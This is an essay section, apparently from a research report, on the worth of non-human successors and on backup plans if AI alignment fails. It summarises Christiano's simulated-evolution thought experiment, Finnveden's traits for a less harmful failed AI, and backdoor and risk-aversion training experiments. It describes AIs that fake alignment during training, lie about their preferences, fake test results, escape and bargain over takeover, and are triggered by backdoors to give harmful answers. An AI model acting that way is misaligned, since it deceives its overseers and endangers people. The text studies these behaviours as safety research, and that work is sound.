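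Partial and impartial reasons for human survival may sometimes conflict. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may favor survival for now, but he expects them eventually to favor ending the species sooner. If so, our descendants might have to choose between loyalty to humanity and what is impartially best. Support for human survival that rests only on impartial reasons will probably depend on circumstances.

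### Value that is easily lost

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a good future depends on many human values at once, and that losing even one of them could ruin it. For example, he suggested that a mind with nearly all our values but no boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time.

Whether value is this fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and a successor has 90 percent of each. If the parts add up, its future has 90 percent of the full value. If they multiply, it has only about 35 percent, and the future of a successor that lacked one part would be worth nothing, however well it did on the others. Boredom seems to fit the multiplying model fairly well, but humor doesn't, because a civilization of curious and affectionate beings who never joked would be poorer than ours but hardly worthless.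 Some parts of value are probably essential and others are not, so the fragility argument is strongest against successors very unlike us.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about all minds, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, though this argument can sound like prejudice in favor of humans. They want humanity to build superintelligence someday, and they think a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans would be dystopian. They object to building it in a hurry, because they expect a superintelligence built that way to produce almost nothing of value, even by a standard that counts all minds. They therefore accept that S could be high but deny that f is high by default.

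Soares illustrates the point with a parable. An engineer is reassured that his AI's values will be complex, because he values complexity. The AI becomes superintelligent and burns every human for fuel, along with the children of young alien civilizations. It then fills many galaxies with puppet shows, performed by puppets that look vaguely human. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever make the same utterance, but the AI has no feelings and there is no audience.

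The aliens in the parable matter for the formula because, without the AI, their civilizations would have survived and contributed to the value of a universe without humans. A successor that spreads and tolerates no neighbors can therefore be worse than no successor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because someone who wants a future with many kinds of minds can't give all the power to a mind that will eliminate the rest.

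If they are right, a rushed artificial successor is a poor fallback, since its makers would probably leave out something essential. A species that evolved after us might be a safer one. Pain, boredom and love for offspring help animals survive, so evolution could plausibly produce them again.

### Successors that feel nothing

Consciousness is perhaps the easiest essential part of a successor to leave out, because nobody knows how to check for it. If only welfare matters, a successor without feelings has no value in itself. It could still be useful to others. Lavazza and Vilaça, for example, suggest that unconscious robots might restart life.

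Shiller argues briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. The interactions of our neurons seem to control what we do, and engineers are getting better at replicating the functions of neurons. If they put enough artificial neurons together in the right structure, the result should act as we do, and we would then face considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences like ours. He admits that this last step is debatable, and he calls it very reasonable to hold that we could never know whether we had created a conscious mind.

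Danaher thinks this uncertainty shouldn't trouble us much. We can't observe other people's consciousness either, so we infer it from their behavior and by analogy with ourselves. If robots behaved as if they were sentient, he would accept that they were. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, which developed in the same way. An AI that learned from human writing might describe feelings because people do, whether or not it had any. Its behavior would still be evidence of sentience, though weaker than the same behavior in a person.

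Suppose a machine civilization would be worth 0.8 if its members were conscious and 0 if they weren't. If we think there is a 40 percent chance that they would be conscious, its expected value is 0.32. A less capable civilization that would be worth 0.5 if its members were conscious, and which we were 90 percent sure would be, has an expected value of 0.45. A planner might therefore prefer successors that copy more of the human brain, since they would probably be more likely to be conscious, even if they would be less capable.

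Some people think that value doesn't require feelings. Torres mentions the view that art and knowledge are valuable in their own right, and traces it to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, whose narrator mourns the loss of poetry, philosophy and music along with the human race. Someone with this view could say that unconscious robots that maintained the museums would preserve something good. The puppet shows count against it, since most people would consider them worthless however elaborate they were. It is also easier to believe that a painting has value by itself if one still imagines someone looking at it.

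### Views that favor extinction

Torres divides views on human extinction into three groups by how they judge a world without humans, setting aside any suffering and early death that led to it. On equivalence views, such a world is neither good nor bad, so extinction can be bad only because of how we die out. On further-loss views, the absence of humans is an additional loss, for example of the happiness or art that would have existed. Pro-extinctionists think a world without us would be better than one in which we survive.

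Torres mostly holds an equivalence view. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened, because no one would be left to miss what humanity might have become. Someone who reasons this way has no obvious reason to create happy successors, since they wouldn't miss anything either if they never existed. That person would still think it extremely important to prevent a violent extinction, and could favor a message that helped a later species avoid a nuclear war, because members of that species would suffer in it. Torres also points out that people who know the world is ending may feel a despair that ordinary disasters don't cause. A fallback that relieved some of that despair would be worth something to the last generation.

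Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm, and wants humanity to end by having no more children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement recommends the same for the sake of the environment. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens.

These people would disagree about a fallback. Benatar's argument seems to count against creating any being that can suffer. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann hoped science would eventually discover how to end all life in the universe, so he would presumably have opposed a plan to start it again. But an environmentalist who objects to what humans do to other species might be happy with a gentler successor.

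The pro-extinctionist category is therefore a poor guide to anyone's view of f. Torres notes that some versions of longtermism and transhumanism (the view that we should use technology to transcend human limits) also belong in it if "human" means only *Homo sapiens*. Shiller belongs in it by the same test, but wants to fill the Earth with flourishing lives, whereas von Hartmann wanted there to be none anywhere. Someone who wants successors only in case humans fail isn't a pro-extinctionist, because she thinks it would be better if humans survived.

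One argument for extinction bears directly on f. Torres lists miseries such as the roughly 1.2 billion people in severe poverty and 50 million in modern slavery as evidence that human life is very bad. A reviewer of the paper replied that we can still talk of progress if more and more people are well off. Torres is skeptical because suffering seems to Torres to count for more than happiness. How much more it counts makes a large difference. Suppose 70 percent of a successor civilization's experiences were good and 30 percent were equally intense but bad. If both kinds counted the same, the civilization's balance would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If suffering counted three times as much, the balance would be 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and an empty universe would be better.

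### What each view implies for f

Few people are certain about any of these views. Someone equally drawn to a welfare view that set f at 0.8 and a human-partial view that set it at 0.2 might average them to 0.5, although philosophers dispute whether values from different moral theories can share a scale. Including a view that set f at 0 would lower the average, but not necessarily to zero.

| View | Worth of a future without humans | Consequence for a fallback |
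|---|---|---|
| Welfare counts equally in any being | Anything from below 0 to above 1, depending on how many successors there are, how well they live and whether they feel anything | Supports one if the successors would have good lives; supports replacement only if they would do better than a future shaped by humans |
| Loyalty to our species (Williams) | Below 1, by an unspecified amount | Ranks it below human survival |
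| A chain of generations (Scheffler) | Well above 0 if successors continue what we care about, lower if they are strangers | Favors heirs who resemble us and arrive soon |
| Humanity has final value (Frick) | Usually below 1, since successors don't replace what is lost | Ranks it below human survival and favors channels that preserve something human |
| Value is complex and fragile (Yudkowsky) | Near 0 by default, but possibly high for successors made with great care | Allows one, but a careless attempt could be worse than nothing |
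| Extinction is bad only because of how we die out | No better or worse than an empty future, unless beings who would exist anyway are helped or harmed | Gives no reason to create successors, though it may favor helping a later species |
| Existence is always a harm (Benatar) | Below 0 if the successors can suffer | Rules out creating them |

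## Artificial minds as successors

If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a good artificial successor has to resemble us in many ways at once, and nobody knows how to write them all down. In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano considers the alternative of rerunning the process that gave us our values.

Christiano asks what an unaligned AI would do with the other stars and galaxies, and mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth. He defines a good successor as an AI he would rather put in control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. An AI worth 0.5 falls well short of that, though it could still be an excellent fallback.

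An AI can also be a moral patient without being a good successor. It might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Christiano worries that compassionate people will confuse the two and conclude that, because an AI's welfare matters, we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, as optimists about succession tend to do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit. If this AI were also much better than humans at seeming human, anyone who objected to giving it the universe would look like a monster.

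### Rerunning evolution

The strategy in Christiano's thought experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Run a computer simulation of Earth.
2. Wait, and restart if necessary, until evolution inside the simulation produces intelligent beings with a civilization.
3. When they are slightly less advanced than we are, check whether they would give control to a civilization they had simulated themselves, rather than risk extinction.
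4. If they would, show them the real world and hand it over.

The simulated beings would count as unaligned AI because they are software that pursues its own ends. They might also be less at risk than we are. Christiano suggests that they could run at about a thousand times our speed, so they would experience ten thousand years in ten of ours. An ecological disaster wouldn't kill them, and they wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they built.

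He doubts that their moral value would depend on fine details of how they arose. It is hard to see why their lives would be worth less if the planets in the simulation were 10 percent smaller than real ones. He has a weaker intuition that shortcuts, such as simulating a smaller population over more generations, wouldn't reduce their value either.

The check in step 3 protects generous civilizations from selfish ones. If every civilization followed the plan, each would give up its own world and receive a new one in someone else's simulation. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Without the check, a selfish civilization could keep its own world and accept another as well.

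Predicting their decision might not require a full simulation. Christiano thinks one could predict what the modern human world would do without simulating more than 100,000 people at a time. If only one civilization in ten would share, the search would take ten times the resources, which he doesn't regard as a serious problem.

But the check has to be very accurate. Suppose ten civilizations in a hundred would share, and the check passes all ten, plus a tenth of the ninety that wouldn't. Nine of the nineteen that pass are then selfish. If a selfish civilization is worth nothing to us and a generous one is worth 1, a civilization that passes has an expected value of 0.53. To meet Christiano's standard of 0.9, the check can pass at most about one in eighty selfish civilizations.

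### Why give strangers the universe?

One argument for the handover is the Golden Rule. Christiano wants to help people in extreme poverty, even if they can offer little in return, because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens. We have all the power over the simulated civilization only because we got here first. If we use that power to keep everything for ourselves, we risk going extinct or building an AI that neither we nor they would be happy with.

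Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as we do, which is why the thought experiment copies evolution closely. An AI that learned to predict text and please customers has a very different history, so we could less easily have been in its place.

He also argues that we might be in such a test ourselves. We have little reason to be sure that we are running the simulation rather than living inside it and being evaluated for kindness. If we are inside it, we get out by being willing to share.

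Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that we are being tested, that passing is worth 1 and that failing is worth nothing. If we refuse to share, we fail any test but get the ordinary gamble, worth 0.9, in the 80 percent of cases where there is no test, for a total of 0.72. If we share, we get 0.2 from the cases where there is a test, plus 0.8 times whatever the aliens' future is worth to us. Sharing is therefore better if that future is worth more than 0.65. Without the chance of a test, it would have to be worth more than 0.9.

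The 20 percent figure is the weak point of this argument. If hardly any civilization ever runs such tests, the chance is close to zero and the argument adds almost nothing. The argument also depends, as Christiano acknowledges, on how well the testers could judge our intentions, and on whether a civilization could seem nice and then break its word.

The argument from caring about aliens directly may overlap with the argument from decision theory, which recommends being nice to them. A reader asked Christiano whether someone who accepts both would be counting the same intuition twice, and he partly agreed. If decision theory explains why the Golden Rule seems right, that intuition is weaker evidence that we value the aliens for their own sake.

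### Objections to the thought experiment

Some readers doubted that we could tell which civilizations would share. One pointed out that we understand very little about how alien societies evolve and behave, so predicting what they would do might be about as hard as aligning an AI. The reply was that anyone who can rerun evolution can also run many experiments, putting individuals and groups in different situations to see what they do. The experimenter could even recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes important decisions.

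The condition for passing is also circular, since we want to hand over only to a civilization that would be careful about its own successors. A generous but careless civilization might give our universe to the first beings it managed to simulate, however cruel they were. One commenter pictured a network in which each civilization has some chance of handing control to each of the others, and some chance of stopping the chain by going extinct or building an aligned AI. We would then have to choose a successor by where its chain was likely to end, while knowing very little about the later civilizations in it.

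Computing power also limits this approach. If we perfectly simulate a civilization that is simulating a third one, the third must use less computing power than the second, and the second less than us. Perfect simulation would therefore only allow a civilization to pass control to a smaller one. We can partly avoid this problem by not running their simulation, because we only need to know how they would react to its result. Simulating a person who believes she has seen the outcome of an enormous computation takes little more computing power than simulating her brain. We would still have to invent an outcome that she found believable.

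Other readers thought that a good unaligned AI is simply an aligned one, because we would be glad for the aliens to have the universe only if their values were close to ours. Some of this disagreement is about words. Alignment in Christiano's sense depends on what an AI is trying to do. If a stranger happens to leave a woman's favorite fruit on her doorstep, he isn't aligned with her, because he wasn't trying to do what she wanted. Likewise, the simulated aliens aren't trying to do what we want, so they aren't aligned with us in this sense even if we would be glad for them to have the universe.

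The distinction matters in practice because researchers might learn which AIs would make good successors without learning how to make an AI do what it is told. Christiano wrote that people had put very little effort into the question of which AIs would be good successors, even compared with alignment, and that it might turn out to be much easier or much harder than alignment.

But the objection has some substance, because anyone who judges a successor to be good has to use their own values to do it. According to Forethought's essay on handing off to AIs that pursue the good, on many philosophical views the objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. If so, a good successor and an AI aligned with wiser versions of ourselves would have much the same aims.

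The simulation might also be a moral disaster. Evolution on Earth involved hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and being eaten. If simulated animals can feel pain, a faithful simulation would repeat this suffering, and so would every restart. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue more generally in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and making them a threat to us.

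Christiano knows that nobody will build an AI this way, and calls the method hideously intractable. He uses it as a counterexample to the view that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. If there are any good successors, he thinks there are probably lots, and that finding the boundary between good and bad ones is an important problem. The example supports the claim that there are some, but it is much weaker evidence that there are lots, because it copies almost everything about how we came to exist. Even if he knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, since it would keep our options open.

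### Value by accident and value on purpose

The unaligned AIs we get will probably come from ordinary commercial training. Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would expect the value of an unaligned AI's own preferences to make up for 25 percent of the expected value we would lose by building it. He added that more thought could move this estimate to 0 or to over 90 percent. The 25 percent guess corresponds roughly to an f of 0.25. If the chance of losing humanity is 50 percent, a fallback project would then have to raise f by 1.5 percentage points to match each percentage point that prevention could cut from the risk, instead of 2 percentage points if f were zero.

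Matthew Barnett defends a more favorable view on total utilitarian grounds in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). In one version of total utilitarianism, a being matters if it has preferences, and unaligned AIs presumably would have them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also expects that they will probably be conscious.

One objection to AI successors is that they might be only 70 percent likely to be conscious, whereas we know humans are. Barnett replies that AIs could also be more conscious than humans, for example because they are more cognitively sophisticated. If conscious AIs' lives would be worth 1.43 times as much as ours, that would offset the 30 percent chance that AIs are not conscious. He adds that AIs might be more inclined than humans toward utilitarian motives. Very few humans seem to be strongly moved by such motives, so a human future may be a fairly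 low standard.

Barnett's comparison depends on where most of the value in a large future would come from. It could be a by-product, as when a civilization needs workers and they happen to enjoy their lives, or someone could create it on purpose by using resources to make lives go as well as possible. Christiano, in the discussion of his own essay, expects the by-product to be too small to matter. Even if an AI's goal is to make certain objects and these turn out to be conscious, he thinks this probably won't produce much valuable experience, because nobody is optimizing for it.

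Suppose that resources deliberately spent on good lives produce a thousand times as much value as resources spent on anything else. If humans devoted 1 percent of a galaxy to good lives and the rest to ordinary purposes, the total value would be 0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11. An AI civilization that devoted nothing to good lives would produce 1, so f, its value relative to that of humans, would be 0.09. If the AIs devoted 2 percent, they would produce about 21, nearly twice as much as humans. If deliberate spending were only ten times as productive as other spending, f would be 0.92 for the AIs that devoted nothing to good lives.

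The result depends on how much more value deliberate effort produces and what share of their resources humans and AIs would give to it. The figure of a thousand is invented, but a large multiple seems plausible, since wild nature and factory farms aren't designed for the welfare of the animals in them. The share that humans and AIs would devote to good lives is harder to estimate.

A critic commenting on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doesn't expect economic production to be the main source of beings in the future, and thinks that people who reflected heavily would become more altruistic. The critic admits that these considerations don't make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI is less valuable. Another commenter expects to share more values with future humans than with unaligned AIs, having much more background in common with them. Christiano expects that once humans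 understand what makes life worth living, they will embrace it more and more as they become wiser.

People share a language, a history and a kind of body with their descendants. An AI might share the language and history, but not the body. How much that matters depends on where benevolence comes from. If people learn it mostly from their culture, an AI trained on human writing could learn some of it too. If it depends on having been cared for as a child, the AI may be able to describe benevolence without having it.

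An AI's by-products could also include suffering. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behavior. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might build worker robots that feel pain for the same reason, and could create vast numbers of them. In that case, the by-products would be bad overall, and an AI without benevolence would be worse than an empty universe.

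### Making a failed AI less harmful

A backup plan for failed alignment would have to give AI systems traits that make a takeover by them less bad, and those traits might last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI with general human-level abilities would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

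In Forethought's *Project Ideas*, Lukas Finnveden considers several candidate traits. The simplest is a lack of spite. A spiteful AI would value thwarting what others want, and human sadism shows that such preferences can arise naturally. Finnveden finds it plausible that training an AI only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes spite more likely. Spite matters a great deal because it could push f far below zero. If there is a 1 percent chance that an AI would create a future worth −10, removing that chance raises f by 0.1.

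Another trait is diminishing returns to resources. Each additional planet is worth less to such an AI than the last, so it has less to gain from taking everything. Finnveden imagines a time when misaligned AIs have escaped and have a credible chance of taking over, but humans could still win. Both sides might then prefer a deal to a war, and an AI that is satisfied with a modest share is easier to make a deal with. If the deal works, humanity survives, so this trait would mostly lower p rather than raise f.

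How the AI makes decisions could also matter. Suppose an AI believes that many distant AIs reason just as it does. If it cooperates, that is evidence that they do too. An AI that follows evidential decision theory would take this evidence into account, while one that follows causal decision theory would consider only the effects of its own action. The evidential AI might therefore help distant civilizations, expecting that they are helping it too, even though they could never communicate. Finnveden thinks some aliens, possibly only a small fraction, have values that overlap a lot with ours, and they would benefit from this cooperation. This is very speculative, and a planner can rely on it much less than on a lack of spite.

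The last of these traits is some concern for humans. An AI that wanted nearly the whole universe for itself could still leave us what Finnveden calls a small utopia, because our solar system is a negligible fraction of what the AI could reach. He thinks the AI could watch us using few resources to make sure we never became competitors. He also suggests that AIs with a sense of justice might be more favorable to us if we had taken their welfare seriously.

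The value of a small utopia depends heavily on one's moral view. On the total view, it is too small to change f much. For someone strongly partial to humans, it might preserve most of what matters. It would also prevent the deaths and suffering of the catastrophe, which are great harms on nearly every moral view.

Finnveden suggests that developers who can't align an AI might still be able to make it kind or unspiteful, because some traits may be much easier to produce than others. Corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct the AI or shut it down, might be very unnatural for a capable system, but a lack of spite need not be equally unnatural. He is more skeptical about giving an AI human values in general, because they are complex and anyone who could do this could probably also make the AI safe.

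In *Plan B* (2025), a talk on training language models to fail less severely, the researcher Julian Stastny gives further reasons to think developers could still influence what an AI wants, even if it behaves well in training only because it expects to pursue its real goal later. Any long-term goal would give the AI this motive, so training doesn't by itself determine whether it wants to make paperclips or to make paperclips and also hurt people, and developers might be able to affect which. The AI would probably use some of the same machinery to pretend to be good as to be bad, and training could alter the shared parts. Lying about its preferences would be risky if researchers were looking for lies, so it might lie about only some of them and leave the rest open to change.

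Some goals are also compatible. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and someone else wants as many red things as possible, the AI could make red paperclips.

Finnveden doubts that rewarding the desired behavior in training would be enough, because the traits have to hold in strange situations where humans are no longer in control, and developers can't train an AI in those situations. He suspects that fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, could produce a shallow fix that only applies to cases like the examples. He would have more confidence in a trait that many models develop under a general training method, without anyone having to search hard for it. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions, test them all and deploy the best one. He calls this a hail-mary effort, since the models might recognize the tests and fake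 the results.

He also says that all of these schemes would be significantly worse than AI that is aligned with human intentions and lets humans correct it. Much of the appeal of studying how training shapes an AI's personality is that it might help with alignment too. He thinks the chance to influence other traits as well makes this research perhaps three times as exciting, but not a hundred times.

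### Training a model to fail badly

Stastny's experiments test whether training that can't stop a model from misbehaving can still change how it misbehaves. The researchers first train in a backdoor, a hidden habit that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They then train the model again without showing it the trigger, as a company would if it didn't know the backdoor existed. Finally, they add the trigger and see what the model does.

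In the first, deliberately silly version, Stastny trained a backdoor into GPT-3.5 that made it say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" in response to a trigger, then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase. He wanted to know whether it would meow in lowercase, and many of the people he asked didn't expect it to. Sometimes the second training removed the backdoor altogether. But in a variant where the model reasoned in writing before answering, it still always meowed, about half the time in lowercase. It had never meowed in lowercase before the second training.

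The main experiment used something more serious. In the first stage, Stastny and his colleagues trained models to give useful answers to harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, if the trigger was present, and to refuse if it wasn't. In the second stage, they trained the models on pairs of answers, one better than the other:

- refusing a harmful request is better than answering it usefully;
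- refusing it is better than giving a useless or misleading answer;
- a useless answer is better than a useful one.

They also trained the models to keep helping with harmless requests, so that the models would remain useful. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples. The models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B, and another language model scored how useful the harmful answers were.

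After the first stage, the answers to harmful requests scored around 7.5 out of 10. Ordinary safety training, which only teaches a model to refuse, barely changed that score. Training with the useless answers greatly reduced the most harmful responses in all three models, although a few remained. When given the trigger, the models still mostly complied, but their advice was now usually useless. The training also noticeably affected some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and barely lowered scores on two standard tests of ability.

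One unwelcome side effect was that the models refused harmful requests less often overall. The training method rewards the better answer in each pair, which was sometimes a useless answer. The extra answers to harmful requests were almost never useful, but Stastny would want a company to test this thoroughly before using the method.

The training may merely have confused the models. To check, another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested replacing the useless answers with refusals in German, and these damaged the backdoor quite a lot. Stastny's explanation is that a model changes widely when it learns to produce something that was previously very unlikely, and that his refusals had all been one stock English sentence, which made a German one very unlikely. When his team repeated the training with more natural refusals, the German ones had a smaller effect and the useless answers did better.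 The German refusals mainly made the models refuse more often, while the useless answers mainly made the advice worse.

Stastny isn't sure how to interpret this result. It could show that a model we have failed to align can still change in ways it has no stake in, which a backup plan requires. Or it could be a small success at alignment, in which case better versions might remove the harmful behavior completely. For someone estimating φ, it is encouraging that one kind of behavior changed while another resisted. But researchers put the backdoor there, and the models probably didn't care whether anyone built a bomb. An AI that did care about its goal might be much harder to influence. Stastny expects that if someone repeatedly retrained the backdoor after his training, the model would eventually become resistant.

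A later paper, *Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026), follows a similar idea. In its example, a user attacks a chatbot with an adversarial prompt and asks how to write hate mail to a public figure. The chatbot cheerfully agrees, but tells him to find invisible stamps that only exist on Tuesdays. In a workshop version of the study, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report that shaping failures this way can make harmful ones less frequent and less serious. This is useful against people who misuse AI, but not against an AI with its own goals, which has no reason to act on the bad advice it gives users.

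### Do the traits last outside training?

Of the traits on Finnveden's list, diminishing returns to resources has the most direct experimental evidence here. The usual model is constant absolute risk aversion, in which an agent gets utility u(x) = −e^(−αx) from an amount of money x, and α measures how cautious the agent is. Utility approaches zero as x grows but never exceeds it, which limits how much any prize can be worth to the agent. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, while a risk-neutral agent would value it at $50.

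Because of this limit, a small payment could be enough to dissuade such an AI from rebelling. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of seizing all the wealth in the world, and otherwise gets nothing. Its utility from rebelling is about −0.1, the same as from a guaranteed payment of $230, so humans could win its cooperation by offering slightly more. But the AI has to trust them to pay. If it thought there was only an 80 percent chance of getting the money, its utility from cooperating could never rise above −0.2, and no payment would be large enough.

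Developers could safely train an AI only on small gambles, while the choice of whether to rebel would have enormous stakes. Zhang and colleagues tested how far caution learned on small gambles carries over to large ones. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy. It chose the cautious option in about 2 percent of these cases before training and about 70 percent after the best training. This is a large change, but an AI that rebelled in 30 percent of its opportunities would not be safe.

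Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make a model risk-averse by describing a character instead of training it on gambles. They wrote twelve versions of a short first-person text about an agent that is "risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with this text in its prompt acted as teacher, and the model being trained learned to respond like the teacher without seeing the text. The training used 960 open-ended situations, on subjects from personal finance to charity, and none had the test's format of a menu of gambles with exact probabilities.

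In one test question, the AI has $70,000 in the bank and can take either an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses all its money. The second gamble has an average net gain about 48 times as large, but an agent with the target level of caution takes the first because it is less likely to lose everything.

The method worked well on the two models from Google's Gemma family, which learned to behave almost exactly like their teachers, but it improved the two Qwen models much less. The results changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". In the new formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained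 directly on gambles. On the Gemma models, direct training did at least as well as character training. Character training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar situations better than direct training, but not reliably.

An added trait can also carry over too far. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, rejecting the favorable bet in every question meant to measure exactly how cautious it was. All four models also came to favor short-term rewards more, which was unintended. A developer who adds one apparently harmless trait to a future successor may be adding others that she doesn't think to test for.

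In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that a model learns a bad habit less if its training prompts explicitly request it. If the prompt tells the model to cheat on a programming test, for example, it learns less of a general tendency to cheat. Similarly, a model told to be generous in every training prompt might learn to be generous only when told to, which would be little help once it stopped taking instructions. This is one reason to leave the description of the character out of the student's prompt, as Dhoot and colleagues did.

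The money in these experiments was imaginary, so no model had a real opportunity to take anything. A model can be cautious in its answers about imaginary money without being cautious about real power. Developers could pay an AI small real sums in training, but they couldn't give it real opportunities to practise turning down control of the world.

Even if the training worked perfectly, a very risk-averse AI might be a poor successor. With α = 0.01, the first thousand dollars provide more than 99.99 percent of the utility that any amount of money could. Such an AI would have almost no reason to do anything with a galaxy, except perhaps to protect what it already has. This would leave room for any other civilizations, but if there are none, the galaxy would stay nearly as empty as if we had no successor.

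## Messages and archives for other civilizations

An archive is useless unless somebody eventually reads it, so this channel depends on whether intelligent life would exist without us, either by evolving again on Earth or by evolving elsewhere. The answer also affects every other fallback. The more value other intelligent life would produce if humanity vanished without doing anything to help (the "value without us"), the less our help is needed.

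### Would intelligence evolve again?

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's 10 billion years as an ordinary star. He assumed that the pace of evolution doesn't depend on how fast a star burns its fuel, so the two timescales could easily have been very different. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, he reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than the Sun ages, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be an odd coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, in which case most planets never produce intelligence, and those that do tend to produce it fairly late.

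He explained the slowness by "hard steps", changes that intelligence requires and that on average take much longer than the time available. The chance that n hard steps have all happened by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If all n steps happen within the time T that a planet is habitable, the last one happens on average at time nT/(n + 1), which is halfway through for one step and four-fifths of the way through for four.

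Carter proposed one or two hard steps. In later models, Earth's biosphere lasts only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before heat or a lack of carbon dioxide kills it. By those estimates, humans arrived 70 to 80 percent of the way through the biosphere's lifespan, which fits two to four steps better. Popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

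Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued in 2021 that the timing of evolutionary transitions on Earth suggests intelligent life is rare. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) concludes that this argument is weaker if the biosphere will last longer, because we would then have arrived earlier in its lifetime. It adds that even a single hard step in evolution could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

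Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. Complex cells and animals may have been unable to evolve until Earth's surface could support them, in which case humans came late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but their explanation fits the same dates without implying that humans were improbable. *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* also rejects Carter's inference, arguing that the near-match between the two timescales doesn't have to mean civilizations are exceedingly rare.

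A later species on Earth would have a head start. If a catastrophe killed all humans but spared the lizards, complex cells and animals would still exist, so only the last step would need repeating. If that step takes W years on average and complex life has T years left, the chance that it happens in time is 1 − e^(−T/W). Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who proposed the lunar archive in *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity’s data on the Moon*, cite an estimate that complex life will last another 600 million years. The chance is then 45 percent if W is 1 billion years, 6 percent if W is 10 billion, and 0.6 percent if W is 100 billion.

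Our own existence tells us very little about W, because nobody exists to ask about it on planets where the last step never happened. We would learn more if several unrelated animals had taken the same step. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are probably not hard to evolve, but technological civilization has evolved only once that we know of. If Mills and colleagues are right, though, the next species wouldn't have to wait for the planet to become suitable.

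In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Paul Christiano guesses that lizards would more likely than not produce a spacefaring civilization before time ran out. He is less confident about a world with only plants. Turchin and Denkenberger consider 600 million years long enough for another intelligent species to evolve, noting that about as much time has passed since the Cambrian explosion, when most kinds of animal first appeared. They deliberately leave out observation selection effects, such as the one that makes our own existence weak evidence that intelligence is likely to evolve, and accept that including them would lower the chances.

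### Other civilizations in space

Aliens might also use the space that humanity would have used. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Robin Hanson and colleagues, 2021) models "loud" or "grabby" aliens, which spread quickly through space and prevent new civilizations from arising wherever they settle. This would explain why we live so early in the history of the universe, since most places will be taken later. A commenter on *Plan E for AI Doom*, an online post about what would still be useful if AI were certain to wipe us out, thinks the model is roughly right. The commenter expects that a signal sent now might not reach the nearest alien frontier for 0.2 to 1 billion years.

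If aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe, our extinction would mostly delay its settlement. Suppose they arrived a billion years after humans would have. The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, so less than 0.1 percent of their energy would have been wasted by then. How the aliens used the stars would matter much more than the delay. If they eventually took 90 percent of the space we would have used, and used it half as well, the result would be worth 45 percent as much as a good human future.

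Little evidence supports any of this. The model relies heavily on when one civilization appeared and on the assumption that some civilizations expand without stopping. If the nearest aliens are too far away to ever get here, or prefer to stay at home, they would add no value in the space we leave empty.

### When a message is worth sending

Whether a message is worth sending depends on four quantities. Let r be the chance that another species on Earth becomes technological, and s the chance that it then survives its own dangerous inventions. Let v be the value of its future if it does, and a the value that aliens would produce in the same space if nobody from Earth used it. Then

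Value without us = rsv + (1 − rs)a

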